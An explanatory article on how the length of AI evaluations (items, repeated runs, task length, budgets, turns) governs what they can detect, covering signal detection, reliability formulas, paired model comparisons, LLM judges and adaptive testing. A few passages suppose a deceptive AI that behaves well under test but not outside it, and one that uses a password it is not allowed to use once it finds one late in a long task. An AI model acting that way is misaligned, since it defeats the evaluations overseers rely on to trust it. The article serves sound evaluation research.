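# How the length of an AI evaluation changes what it can detect

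## What can be long in an evaluation, and what it means to detect something

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which people give the system questions, tasks or conversations and score what it does. Developers, regulators and researchers use these tests to judge what a system can do and how far to trust it, and a test's length affects what they can conclude. Length can mean several things, including how long a conversation lasts and how long a task would take a person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave human judges five minutes to exchange text messages with two hidden partners, one a person and one a language model, and then asked which was the person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* can measure programming tasks that would take a skilled person up to about sixteen hours. METR, a research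 organisation that tests how much work AI systems can do unaided, warns that its estimates beyond that length are unreliable.

The 192-fold ratio between sixteen hours and five minutes means almost nothing because the two figures measure different kinds of time. The five minutes are clock time that the judge and both partners spend together, while the sixteen hours are how long a human expert would need. An AI agent (a language model that acts in many steps with tools, through software called a scaffold) is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, partly because it often writes code in one go and looks fewer things up.

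### Five kinds of length

| Length | What the evaluator counts | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Questions or tasks that each get their own score | The evaluator |
| Runs | Attempts at the same item, each from a fresh start | The evaluator |
| Task length | Working time a human expert needs | The task itself |
| Budget | Tokens (word pieces), minutes or actions the system may use in a run | The evaluator |
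| Turns | Messages or actions by the system, each with the reply it receives | The evaluator's ceiling, and then the course of the conversation |

Most of these are software settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect ai*, a reference page for its testing software Inspect, lists separate options for how many items to use, how many times to repeat them, and the maximum number of messages, tokens or turns, or amount of time, to allow. In an example from the institute's *Setting Limits*, each attempt at a hacking exercise gets ten minutes of working time, with a fallback limit of thirty minutes of elapsed time.

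Task length differs from the other kinds of length because an evaluator who wants a longer task has to find or build one. It is also distinct from budget, though the two are easy to confuse. A task that takes an expert two hours is a two-hour task whether the agent gets ten minutes or a week. A tight budget can make a capable system fail, so METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

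Runs must be counted separately because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for evaluations, notes that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. METR launches six independent runs of every task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra runs would improve the estimate of its success rate only on the tasks with mixed results. To learn more about the kinds of task it always passes or always fails, an evaluator needs different tasks.

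The chat test had no set number of turns. Five-minute conversations had a median of eight messages, or about four questions with their answers. A fifteen-minute version produced 22 messages per conversation.

### What a test has to tell apart, and how it goes wrong

Testers use the chat test to tell a person from a model, and most benchmarks to tell a weaker system from a stronger one. Safety testers have the harder job of telling an aligned system, which does what its developers and users intend whether or not anyone is checking, from a deceptive one, which behaves well during the test but would behave otherwise outside it. A deceptive system may try to pass as aligned, just as the model in the chat test tries to pass as human, so the tester faces an opponent in both cases.

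All three tests can fail in two ways. A false positive is detecting something that is not there: the judge takes a person for a machine, two equally good models appear to differ, or a sound system looks deceptive. A false negative is a miss, such as a clean report on a deceptive system. Power is the chance that a test of a given size detects a real difference, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate. Power depends on the size of the difference, so a test with ample power to detect a large difference may have almost none to detect a small one. Miller (2024) applied these concepts to language model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and his worked example uses the conventional targets of a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

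When a test has low power, a failure to find a difference is easy to misread as evidence that there is none. The Turing test has this problem by design, because a model passes when judges do no better than chance, and careless judges do no better than chance against anything. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and in the five-minute games their judges picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time. This rules out blind guessing, but it does not establish that the test had much power against a subtler imitation, since ELIZA is far cruder than the language models in the study.

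### How evidence adds up

One exchange in a chat, or one answer in an exam, is seldom conclusive. Alan Turing, who also proposed the chat test, explained clearly how weak clues combine in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking manuscript from the Second World War that was typeset only in 2015. He scored each clue by dividing the probability of seeing it if a theory is true by the probability of seeing it if the theory is false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. The ratios of independent clues multiply, so their logarithms add.

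Turing's example is a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, and on Turing's invented figures two thirds of heart-failure victims do so, against a quarter of other men, which gives a ratio of 8/3 in favour of heart failure. His father died of heart failure, which gives a ratio of 2.4, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which gives a ratio of 10. The product of the three ratios is 64. Turing converted each ratio to decibans by taking ten times its base-10 logarithm, so the clues are worth 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, or 18.1 in total. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds before any clue were 1 to 4, and the final odds are 64/4, or 16 to 1 in favour.

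The starting odds matter a good deal. If one AI system in a thousand were deceptive, evidence of the same strength would still leave odds of about 16 to 1 against deception.

To get from here to a rule about length, suppose that each exchange in a chat yields a score for how machine-like the partner seems. Scores scatter in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for machines lies a distance d′ above the average for people. This distance, d-prime, is the usual measure of how separable two things are. With bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is just d′ times the score, less a constant, so adding up the evidence amounts to adding up the scores. Over n independent exchanges the gap between the two averages grows n-fold. The scatter grows only √n-fold, because random errors partly cancel. Measured in units of scatter, the separation is therefore

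d′ after n exchanges = √n × d′ for one exchange.

A judge with two partners should pick the one with the higher total as the machine. The difference between two totals scatters √2 times as widely as either total alone, so the chance of a correct choice is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Take an illustrative d′ of 0.2 per exchange:

| Independent exchanges | Combined d′ | Correct choices |
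|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 61% |
| 11 | 0.66 | 68% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 76% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 92% |

The five-minute chat allowed roughly four exchanges, and the fifteen-minute version roughly eleven. Doubling the separation always takes four times the length.

An accuracy of 76% is also far too low to justify acting on the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge faces a single partner and may mistake no more than 5% of real people for machines. To catch 80% of the machines under that limit, the judge needs a d′ of about 2.5, which takes about 155 exchanges at a d′ of 0.2 per exchange.

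Written text follows a similar law. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, showed that for a fixed rate of false alarms, the best possible detector's chance of missing machine-written text shrinks roughly as e^(−nD). Here n is the number of tokens and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities are from those of human writing. Better models have a smaller D, and halving D doubles the text a detector needs. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) concludes that any difference between human and machine text becomes detectable with enough sentences. The proof is correct, but it assumes a detector that knows both sets of probabilities exactly and receives independent samples, and no real judge meets those conditions.

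*Deferred decision in human signal detection* (Swets and Birdsall, 1967) tested how well people add up evidence. Six high-school students listened for a faint tone in noise, with six chances to hear it on each trial. Three of them rated how likely a tone was on a four-step scale, and their average d′ rose from 1.07 after one interval to 2.92 after six, slightly better than the 2.62 that the square-root rule predicts. The other three, whose training allowed only yes or no, went from 1.19 to 2.34, well short of the predicted 2.91. Swets and Birdsall suspected that the yes-or-no listeners were discarding information about the strength of each impression. The groups were small, but a repetition of the experiment found the same difference. A chat judge who labels each reply "human" or "machine" and then counts the labels may lose evidence in the same way.

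The bigger problem for the rule is its assumption that observations are independent. In an earlier set of listening experiments, Swets, Shipley and colleagues, in *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, confirmed square-root growth when the background noise changed from one observation to the next. They also replayed identical noise each time, and estimated from the results that about half of the noise affecting a listener came from inside the listener. Replays can average out only this internal noise. If the internal and external noise have equal variance, d′ can rise by a factor of at most √2, however many replays there are.

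Running a model repeatedly on the same items averages out the model's randomness, but not the luck of which items are in the test. Even new items may overlap in the information they provide. The 9,622 questions in DROP, a reading test, fall into only 588 groups of related questions, and Miller found that the true uncertainty in a model's score was about three times what the simple formula gives. By the square-root rule, the test therefore provides as much information as roughly 1,000 independent questions. Replies in a conversation can overlap too. A partner who writes in lower-case slang in the first reply will probably do so in the tenth, and the judge learns nothing new from seeing the same habit again.

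### More precision or wider reach

Making an evaluation longer can change either n or d′ in the formula √n × d′. More items and more runs raise n, which reduces random error in what the test already measures. Longer tasks, bigger budgets and extra turns can change d′ by bringing out conduct that a short test never elicits.

METR distinguishes a long task from a large number of short ones. It counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the work. A real multi-hour task looks more like debugging a complex system, "where each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that loses track of its own earlier attempts after five hours would still do well on the maths problems, so adding more of them would not reveal the weakness.

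The same holds for misconduct. A system might behave well until it finds a password it isn't allowed to use, in a task where the password appears only after several hours of work. In a ten-minute version of that task, this system and an aligned one would do exactly the same things, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the run provides zero decibans of evidence. Ten thousand such runs would still provide zero decibans and would only narrow the error bar around a wrong conclusion.

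A longer run can give a difference the chance to appear, but it doesn't guarantee that one will. Jones and Bergen suggest that chats of an hour or more might be a harder test, but extending them from five minutes to fifteen did not enable their judges to pick out the language models.

In practice, a longer test often has both more tasks and longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. By the square-root rule, a third more tasks should narrow an interval by only about 14%, so most of the improvement probably came from the long tasks, which were in the range where that model had begun to fail. The long tasks were also harder to measure. METR had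 timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

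## How many items and repeats it takes to tell two systems apart

More than a century ago, psychologists worked out how length affects the precision of exams taken by people. Their framework, classical test theory, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a test-taker would get over endless equivalent versions of the test. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that the investigator has to decide what counts as an equivalent version. For an AI system, an equivalent version might be a set of new questions or only a new run of the same questions, and each choice gives a different true score and a different error.

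Errors are random and unrelated to true scores, so across a group of test-takers the variances add:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. It runs from 0, where the differences between scores are pure noise, to 1, where there is no noise. It also equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test, so testers can estimate it from that correlation. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.84. The errors then have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.84), or 4 points. Two systems whose true scores are 6 points apart would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in seven.

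### What lengthening does to reliability

In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula that links a test's reliability to its length. To derive it, we scale the observed scores of a test with reliability r so that their variance is 1. True scores then have variance r and errors have variance 1 − r. Next, we join k equivalent versions of the test end to end and add up the scores.

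- Each true score becomes k times as large, so the variance of true scores becomes k²r.
- The errors are independent, so their variances add up to k(1 − r).
- The new reliability is k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)), which simplifies to **kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)**.

A test with a reliability of 0.60 reaches 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 at double length and 2.4/2.8 = 0.86 at four times the length. The length needed for a target reliability r is easier to find from the ratio r/(1 − r), which grows in proportion to length. That ratio is 1.5 at a reliability of 0.60 and 9 at 0.90, so raising reliability from 0.60 to 0.90 takes six times as many items. Reaching 0.95 takes almost thirteen times as many. This is equivalent to the square-root rule for d′, because when the ratio of true variance to error variance grows k-fold, the ratio of the standard deviations grows √k-fold.

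The derivation of the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the added parts are parallel, meaning that each test-taker has the same true score on every part and that the errors are independent and equally large. Real items seldom meet these conditions. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (Ellis, 2023) proves that the formula still holds approximately for long tests, whatever mix of abilities the items require, if the tester draws the items at random from a large pool and the errors are independent once the test-takers' abilities are fixed.

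The formula's predictions are less accurate for short tests. In Ellis's simulations of tests of up to 50 items, its predictions of average reliability were off by at most 0.02 when all the items measured one ability. When the items measured five unrelated abilities, the largest errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and the formula overestimated the reliability of longer tests when predicting from short ones. Many AI benchmarks also mix subjects, so a forecast from a pilot of twenty questions may be too high.

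Human test-takers pose a further problem because they change during the test. If they tire, their true scores change between the first hour and the fifth, and because some people tire faster than others, the later questions partly measure stamina. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009) reports an experiment in which 239 first-year university students took versions of the SAT, an American admissions exam, lasting three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. The students felt more tired after the longer versions but performed better on them on average.

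Time pressure harms reliability more clearly, because people who run out of time on a multiple-choice test guess the remaining answers, which adds error but no information. Adding questions without adding time can therefore make a test less reliable, as Attali showed in *Reliability of Speeded Number-right Multiple-choice Tests* (2004). The formula suits language models better than people, because a model that receives each question in a fresh conversation cannot tire or benefit from practice. The closest equivalent to running out of time is a token limit that cuts off an answer.

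### Telling 70% from 75%

Reliability describes how well a test ranks a whole group. An evaluator comparing only two systems usually wants to know whether the gap between them is real. For items marked right or wrong, a short calculation gives the required test length.

The score on a single item has variance p(1 − p), where p is the system's accuracy. This comes to 0.21 for a system at 70% and 0.1875 for one at 75%. If each system answers its own n items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.3975/n). To hold false positives to 5%, the evaluator counts a gap as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Hence

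n = 2.80² × 0.3975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 items per system.

With 200 items per system, the evaluator would miss the difference four times in five.

Comparing two systems usually takes far fewer items if both answer the same ones. Items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, leaving only the share d on which they disagree. In the formula, 0.3975 becomes d minus the square of the gap. Two systems at 70% and 75% whose successes were independent would disagree on 40% of items, and the formula would again give 1,250. Real systems tend to get the same questions wrong, so they disagree less.

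| Accuracies | Separate items for each system | Same items, 20% disagreement | Same items, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 620 | 310 |
| 70% and 73% | 3,550 | 1,740 | 860 |
| 70% and 72% | 8,100 | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| 70% and 71% | 32,600 | 15,700 | 7,800 |

Halving the gap between two systems roughly quadruples the number of items needed to tell them apart, in every column. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned language technology researchers that small test sets can detect only large improvements.

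How much testing both systems on the same items reduces the number needed depends on how alike the systems are. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them, which take up less memory. Using the same items cut the number needed by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by 2.3 to 14.7 on individual benchmarks. The number needed depended more on how often the models disagreed than on how hard the questions were. GPQA is a harder exam than MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but it needed only about a third as many items, because compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 5% of GPQA's questions and 14% of MMLU's.

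Comparing a model with its compressed copy is close to the best case for pairing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models from different developers on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. Analysing the shared questions as pairs cut the standard error of each comparison from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of model pairs that looked different stayed at five out of fifteen. The models scored only 24% to 29%, so a good part of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which two models have no reason to make on the same questions.

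Comparing every pair of six systems takes fifteen tests, and each one can produce a false positive. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. Among the real models, only three of the five apparent differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. For six systems, the simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by fifteen. Keeping 80% power for each pair then takes about 1.8 times as many items.

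Some new benchmarks are too small to rank their top systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items, and its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. With false positives held to 1%, the smallest gap it can reliably detect among those five is 3.6 points, but the largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points. *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language because it has only about 26 items per language.

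To show that two systems are equally good, the evaluator has to choose a margin and show that the gap between them lies inside it. For a typical compressed model on MMLU and a margin of two points either way, 80% power takes about 3,000 items. Singh calculates 2,164, but the formula allows for the estimate straying towards only one edge of the margin, when it can stray towards either, so 2,164 items give about 60% power. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed, as Singh says.

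### Running the same items again

How much repeats help depends on how random the model's answers are. If a model answers each of n items K times, the variance of its average score is

(variance between items + variance within items / K) / n.

Scores vary between items because some questions are harder for the model than others, and within items because the model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong. Miller gives an example where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which makes the variance within items twice the variance between them. In that case, running each item twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

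Miller recommends that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that giving two models the same 969 questions is enough to detect a three-point gap. The calculation assumes scoring with no randomness, which is possible when the evaluator can read the probability a model gives to the correct answer. If each model instead writes out one answer per question, Miller's formula and example figures give about 3,900 questions for the same gap. Repeating each question can make up for some of the shortfall. On a 198-question test, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, but even unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

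For a fixed number of answers, new items are more useful than repeats, because a new item helps to average out both the variance between items and the variance between answers to the same item. Repeats make sense when items are scarce or expensive to write, or when the evaluator cares about particular items.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how repeatable a model's answers are. Two Llama and two Qwen models, all with seven or eight billion parameters, answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Cacioli split the ten runs into halves, correlated per-question accuracy between the halves, and applied the Spearman-Brown formula to get reliabilities of 0.966 to 0.996. Three runs per question would be enough for a reliability of 0.90.

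These figures come from treating each question as a test-taker and each run as an item. A reliability of 0.97 means that the questions a model tends to get right in one batch of runs are the ones it tends to get right in the next. That is easy to achieve when so many results never vary. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 questions wrong in all ten runs and 524 right in all ten. High reliability does not show that the test can tell two models apart, because two identical copies of Llama 3 would each have a reliability of about 0.97.

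Cacioli's data also suggest that repeats help less in practice than in Miller's example. The reliability of a single run was between 0.74 and 0.96, so randomness within questions made up between 4% and about 27% of the variance in scores. Even unlimited repeats could not reduce the variance of these models' average scores by more than that. Repeats can help more when two systems answer the same questions, because much of the variance between questions then cancels out but the randomness within them does not.

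The repeats did help show changes on individual questions that an average hides. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on average. Cacioli excluded the questions on which both versions were at 0% or 100%, leaving 952. Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 34% of these and reliably worse on 28%. It did worse in physics and better in law, psychology and economics. A comparison with one run per question and the randomness switched off missed 42% of the reliable changes.

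### When another model does the scoring

Many tests ask for essays, advice or other open-ended answers, and evaluators often use another language model to judge them. Classical test theory combines the judge's errors with all other errors. Generalizability theory, which Lee and Harris describe as an extension of classical test theory, estimates each source of error separately. In a writing exam, the sources might be the essay topics and the raters. With enough data, an examiner can predict how adding topics, raters or both would change reliability.

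Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this method to AI judges. The study covered 42 systems, with each of 14 models run under three prompt set-ups. Nine AI judges each scored the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5, for a total of 350,000 judgments. The prompts came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand had screened for items on which systems' scores differed widely.

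A judge who is harsh on everyone does no harm to a comparison, since every system loses the same amount. The trouble comes from a judge who likes one system's style and gives it an extra half point on every item. This is system-by-judge variance, and it enters the error in a comparison like this:

error variance = (system-by-item variance / items) + (system-by-judge variance / judges) + (remaining variance / (items × judges))

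Repeated scoring of the same answer reduces part of the remaining variance too. The middle term does not contain the number of items. A thousand items marked by the same judge repeat the same preference a thousand times, and the average settles on the wrong value. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can therefore rise no higher than

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance).

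Anand estimated this ceiling for a single judge drawn from either of two pools. The smaller pool has six current models from two companies. The larger pool adds a deliberately weak judge, an older model, and a duplicate of one of the six accessed through a different provider.

| Items | Ceiling for one judge, pool of nine | Ceiling for one judge, pool of six | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items (nine / six) |
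|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |

The usual standard for acceptable reliability is 0.8. No item set reaches it with the larger pool, but three of the four do with the smaller pool, which better reflects what an evaluator would use today. MT-Bench falls just short at 0.798, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.87.

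Averaging several judges raises the ceiling, and the Spearman-Brown formula, applied to judges instead of items, predicts by how much. Averaging two judges would raise MT-Bench's 0.60 with the larger pool to 0.75, and averaging four would raise it to 0.86. When Anand averaged real judges in groups of two and three, the remaining disagreement was close to the formula's prediction.

Anand advises evaluators to add judges first, but even a panel as large as the 25 judges in the table needs a reasonable number of items, because systems differ in which items suit them. On Anand's variance estimates, no number of judges could raise the reliability of thirty MT-Bench items above about 0.82. With the benchmark's full 80 items, about five judges would be enough to reach 0.8.

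Changing the judging instructions can be more efficient than adding items or repeats. On matched data, using MT-Bench's own scoring template, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding raised the single-judge ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

Anand got an even better result by asking judges which of two answers was better. Four judges compared each of twelve systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. Judges who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree on which of two answers they prefer. However, the judges favoured the answer they saw first, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The 0.986 comes from averaging the two orders, and an evaluator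 has to do the same in practice.

A ceiling of 0.986 also overstates precision, because the systems in this part of the study won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, and systems that far apart are easy to rank. Even with unlimited items, judges' remaining disagreements prevent a single judge from resolving gaps below about nine percentage points. The median of the 53 published win-rate improvements that Anand collected was seven points, which is below that limit. Anand's threshold is also lenient, because it is the smallest observed gap that would count as significant, and an evaluator would miss a true gap of that size half the time.

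### What a longer test cannot correct

A benchmark score usually stands in for something else, such as how useful a system will be at work. Random error weakens the correlation between the score and this outside criterion, so lengthening the test strengthens it, up to a point. If the original test has reliability R and correlates r with the criterion, and lengthening raises its reliability to R′, the new correlation is r × √(R′/R). Since R′ cannot exceed 1, the correlation cannot exceed

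r / √R.

If a test with a reliability of 0.60 correlates 0.40 with performance at work, doubling its length raises the correlation to 0.45, and quadrupling it raises the correlation to 0.48. The limit is 0.52, the correlation between the true score and performance at work, because more items of the same kind only bring the observed score closer to the true score. To get past 0.52, the evaluator needs items of a different kind, or a better measure of performance at work.

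One case in Anand's study fits this pattern. On SummEval, a collection of article summaries rated by human experts, Anand went from one judge and ten items to nine judges and fifty items. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems rose from 0.596 to 0.710 and then stopped improving. The formula gives a limit of 0.707. The formula applies to ordinary correlations, and Anand used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, so the levelling-off is expected but the close match is partly luck.

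Scoring errors can distort results more than a shortage of items. Singh changed the filter that extracts a model's final answer on a school mathematics test, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57% even though its output was identical.

### Why close systems need longer tests

A test's reliability depends on the group taking it. Suppose a benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 across a broad mix of old and new models. Among the leading models, true scores might be spread half as widely, with a quarter of the variance. If the errors stay the same size, reliability falls to 0.69, and the benchmark has to be four times as long to get back to 0.90.

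Anand found a drop of this kind after restricting the comparison to ten frontier models. The share of score variance due to differences between systems fell from 16.6% to 1.9% on the screened items and from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench. It stayed higher on Arena-Hard, at 15.7%. Neighbouring systems in the top ten were about 0.01 points apart on the five-point scale. A single judge put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and using three judges hardly helped. A gap that small may not matter to someone choosing between two systems, but a leaderboard will still rank one above the other.

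Two systems are harder to tell apart when both score high. Going from 70% to 75% multiplies a system's odds of success on an item by about 1.29. The same improvement in odds takes a system from 95% to only 96.1%, and detecting it with separate items for each system takes about 5,900 items instead of 1,250. Nearly all of those items are too easy for either system to get wrong, so an evaluator can use many fewer by choosing harder ones.

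## Shortening a test by choosing the items as it runs

An improvement that raises a system's score from 95% to 96.1% on easy items would raise it from 50% to 56% on harder ones, where detecting the improvement would take about 1,000 items per system instead of 5,900. But the evaluator would have to know which items suit the system before testing it. An adaptive test avoids this problem by choosing each item based on the answers so far.

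### How much one answer is worth

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for exams. These models place test-takers and items on the same scale. In the two-parameter model, the chance that a system with ability θ gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises around that point. Zero on the ability scale is usually the average ability of the systems used to fit the model, and one unit is the standard deviation of their abilities. METR fits a similar curve to its tasks, but uses the time humans take to complete a task in place of difficulty.

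Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows the estimate of ability. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is

a²P(1 − P).

Information adds up across items, as the square of d′ does in the square-root rule, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore takes 11.1 units of information. With a discrimination of 1.5, the number of items needed depends heavily on how well they match the system:

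| Item difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Items for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the system's ability | 50% | 0.56 | 20 |
| One unit too easy | 82% | 0.34 | 34 |
| Two units too easy | 95% | 0.10 | 110 |
| Three units too easy | 99% | 0.02 | 455 |

Items that are too hard by the same amounts give equally little information. Discrimination matters even more because the formula squares it, so halving it to 0.75 raises the number of matched items needed from 20 to about 80. Lucky guesses also reduce information, and a three-parameter model accounts for them by adding a minimum chance of success. With four answer options and a minimum of 25%, the information from a matched item falls from 0.56 to 0.34, and the test needs 33 items.

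### An adaptive test, step by step

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe a complete procedure, which they call ATLAS:

1. **Calibrate the item bank.** The evaluator collects the right and wrong answers of many existing models on every item and fits the item parameters. Li and colleagues used more than 3,000 models and the three-parameter version.
2. **Start.** The software assumes an ability of 0 and gives the item whose difficulty is closest to that.
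3. **Estimate.** After each answer, it recalculates the ability from all the answers so far, combined with a starting assumption about how abilities are spread.
4. **Pick the next item.** It calculates the information that each unused item would provide at the current estimate, then picks at random from the best five so that the test does not depend on the same few items every time.
5. **Stop.** The test ends when the standard error falls below a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

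Suppose the bank has items of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and abilities follow a standard normal distribution. If a system correctly answers a first item of difficulty 0, its most probable ability is 0.49, so the next item has that difficulty. If the system gets that item wrong, the estimate drops to 0.13. If it then gets an item of difficulty 0.13 right, the estimate rises to 0.41. These changes get smaller as answers accumulate.

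Adaptive tests for people have typically matched the precision of conventional tests with about half as many items, a finding that dates back to the 1980s. Adaptive testing can probably shorten language model benchmarks even more, because their creators seldom screen items for difficulty as carefully as exam boards do.

### Stopping when the question is only "above or below"

Sometimes an evaluator needs to know only whether a system is above or below a threshold. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for when to stop testing, for such questions during the Second World War. The evaluator picks one ability level just above the threshold and one just below it, and updates the likelihood ratio between them after every answer. To keep the chance of wrongly placing a system above the threshold, and of wrongly placing one below it, to about 5% each, the evaluator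 continues until the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction, or 12.8 of Turing's decibans.

Suppose the two abilities are half a unit above and half a unit below the threshold, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty exactly at the threshold. The stronger system would get 68% of the items right and the weaker one 32%. Each right answer adds 3.3 decibans of evidence for "above", and each wrong answer adds 3.3 decibans for "below". The evaluator can stop as soon as the numbers of right and wrong answers differ by four.

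This takes about 10 items on average for either system, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 19. A system one unit above the threshold needs about six. A system exactly at the threshold needs 16 on average, but some runs last much longer, so evaluators usually set a maximum.

An evaluator cannot get the same saving by repeating an ordinary significance test until it gives a significant result. Testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches would produce a false positive about 19% of the time. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that even valid stopping rules save little when two models are close, and may require almost the whole benchmark.

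### What adaptive tests have saved

The first short benchmarks for language models were fixed subsets. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used item response theory and clustering to choose about 100 items per benchmark, and predicted full scores to within about two percentage points. This careful selection may not have been necessary. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that most of the methods did worse than taking a random sample and using a regression to predict the missing results.

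Studies of this kind can also overstate accuracy. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies compared their predictions with scores that included the sampled items. If a short test uses half of a benchmark, half of the full score is already known.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) selected test items adaptively. They fitted the two-parameter model to results from 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. They then tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each of six other models from across its training. To measure noise, they added up every rise and fall in a model's score and divided the total by its net gain over training. This ratio is about 1 when the score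 climbs steadily.

| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by percentage correct | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, scored by estimated ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, scored by estimated ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen items gave a curve nearly as steady as 500 random items did. Most of the improvement came from choosing the items, since using random items and scoring models by estimated ability helped only in small tests. The 100-item subsets from *tinyBenchmarks* scored 30.5, worse than random items. Estimating ability was more useful for predicting how models would rank on a second benchmark of the same skill.

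Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random 100-item sample of MMLU contained 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive sample.

Adaptive tests work well during training because a model begins by guessing and ends up competent, so no fixed set of items suits it throughout. On HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping the test once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The test needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

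Li and colleagues tested finished models and needed an average of 41 HellaSwag items from a bank of 5,600. Their ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. But the test was supposed to stop at a standard error of 0.1, which implies an average difference of about 0.08. One likely reason for the excess is that the stopping formula treats the estimated item parameters as exact.

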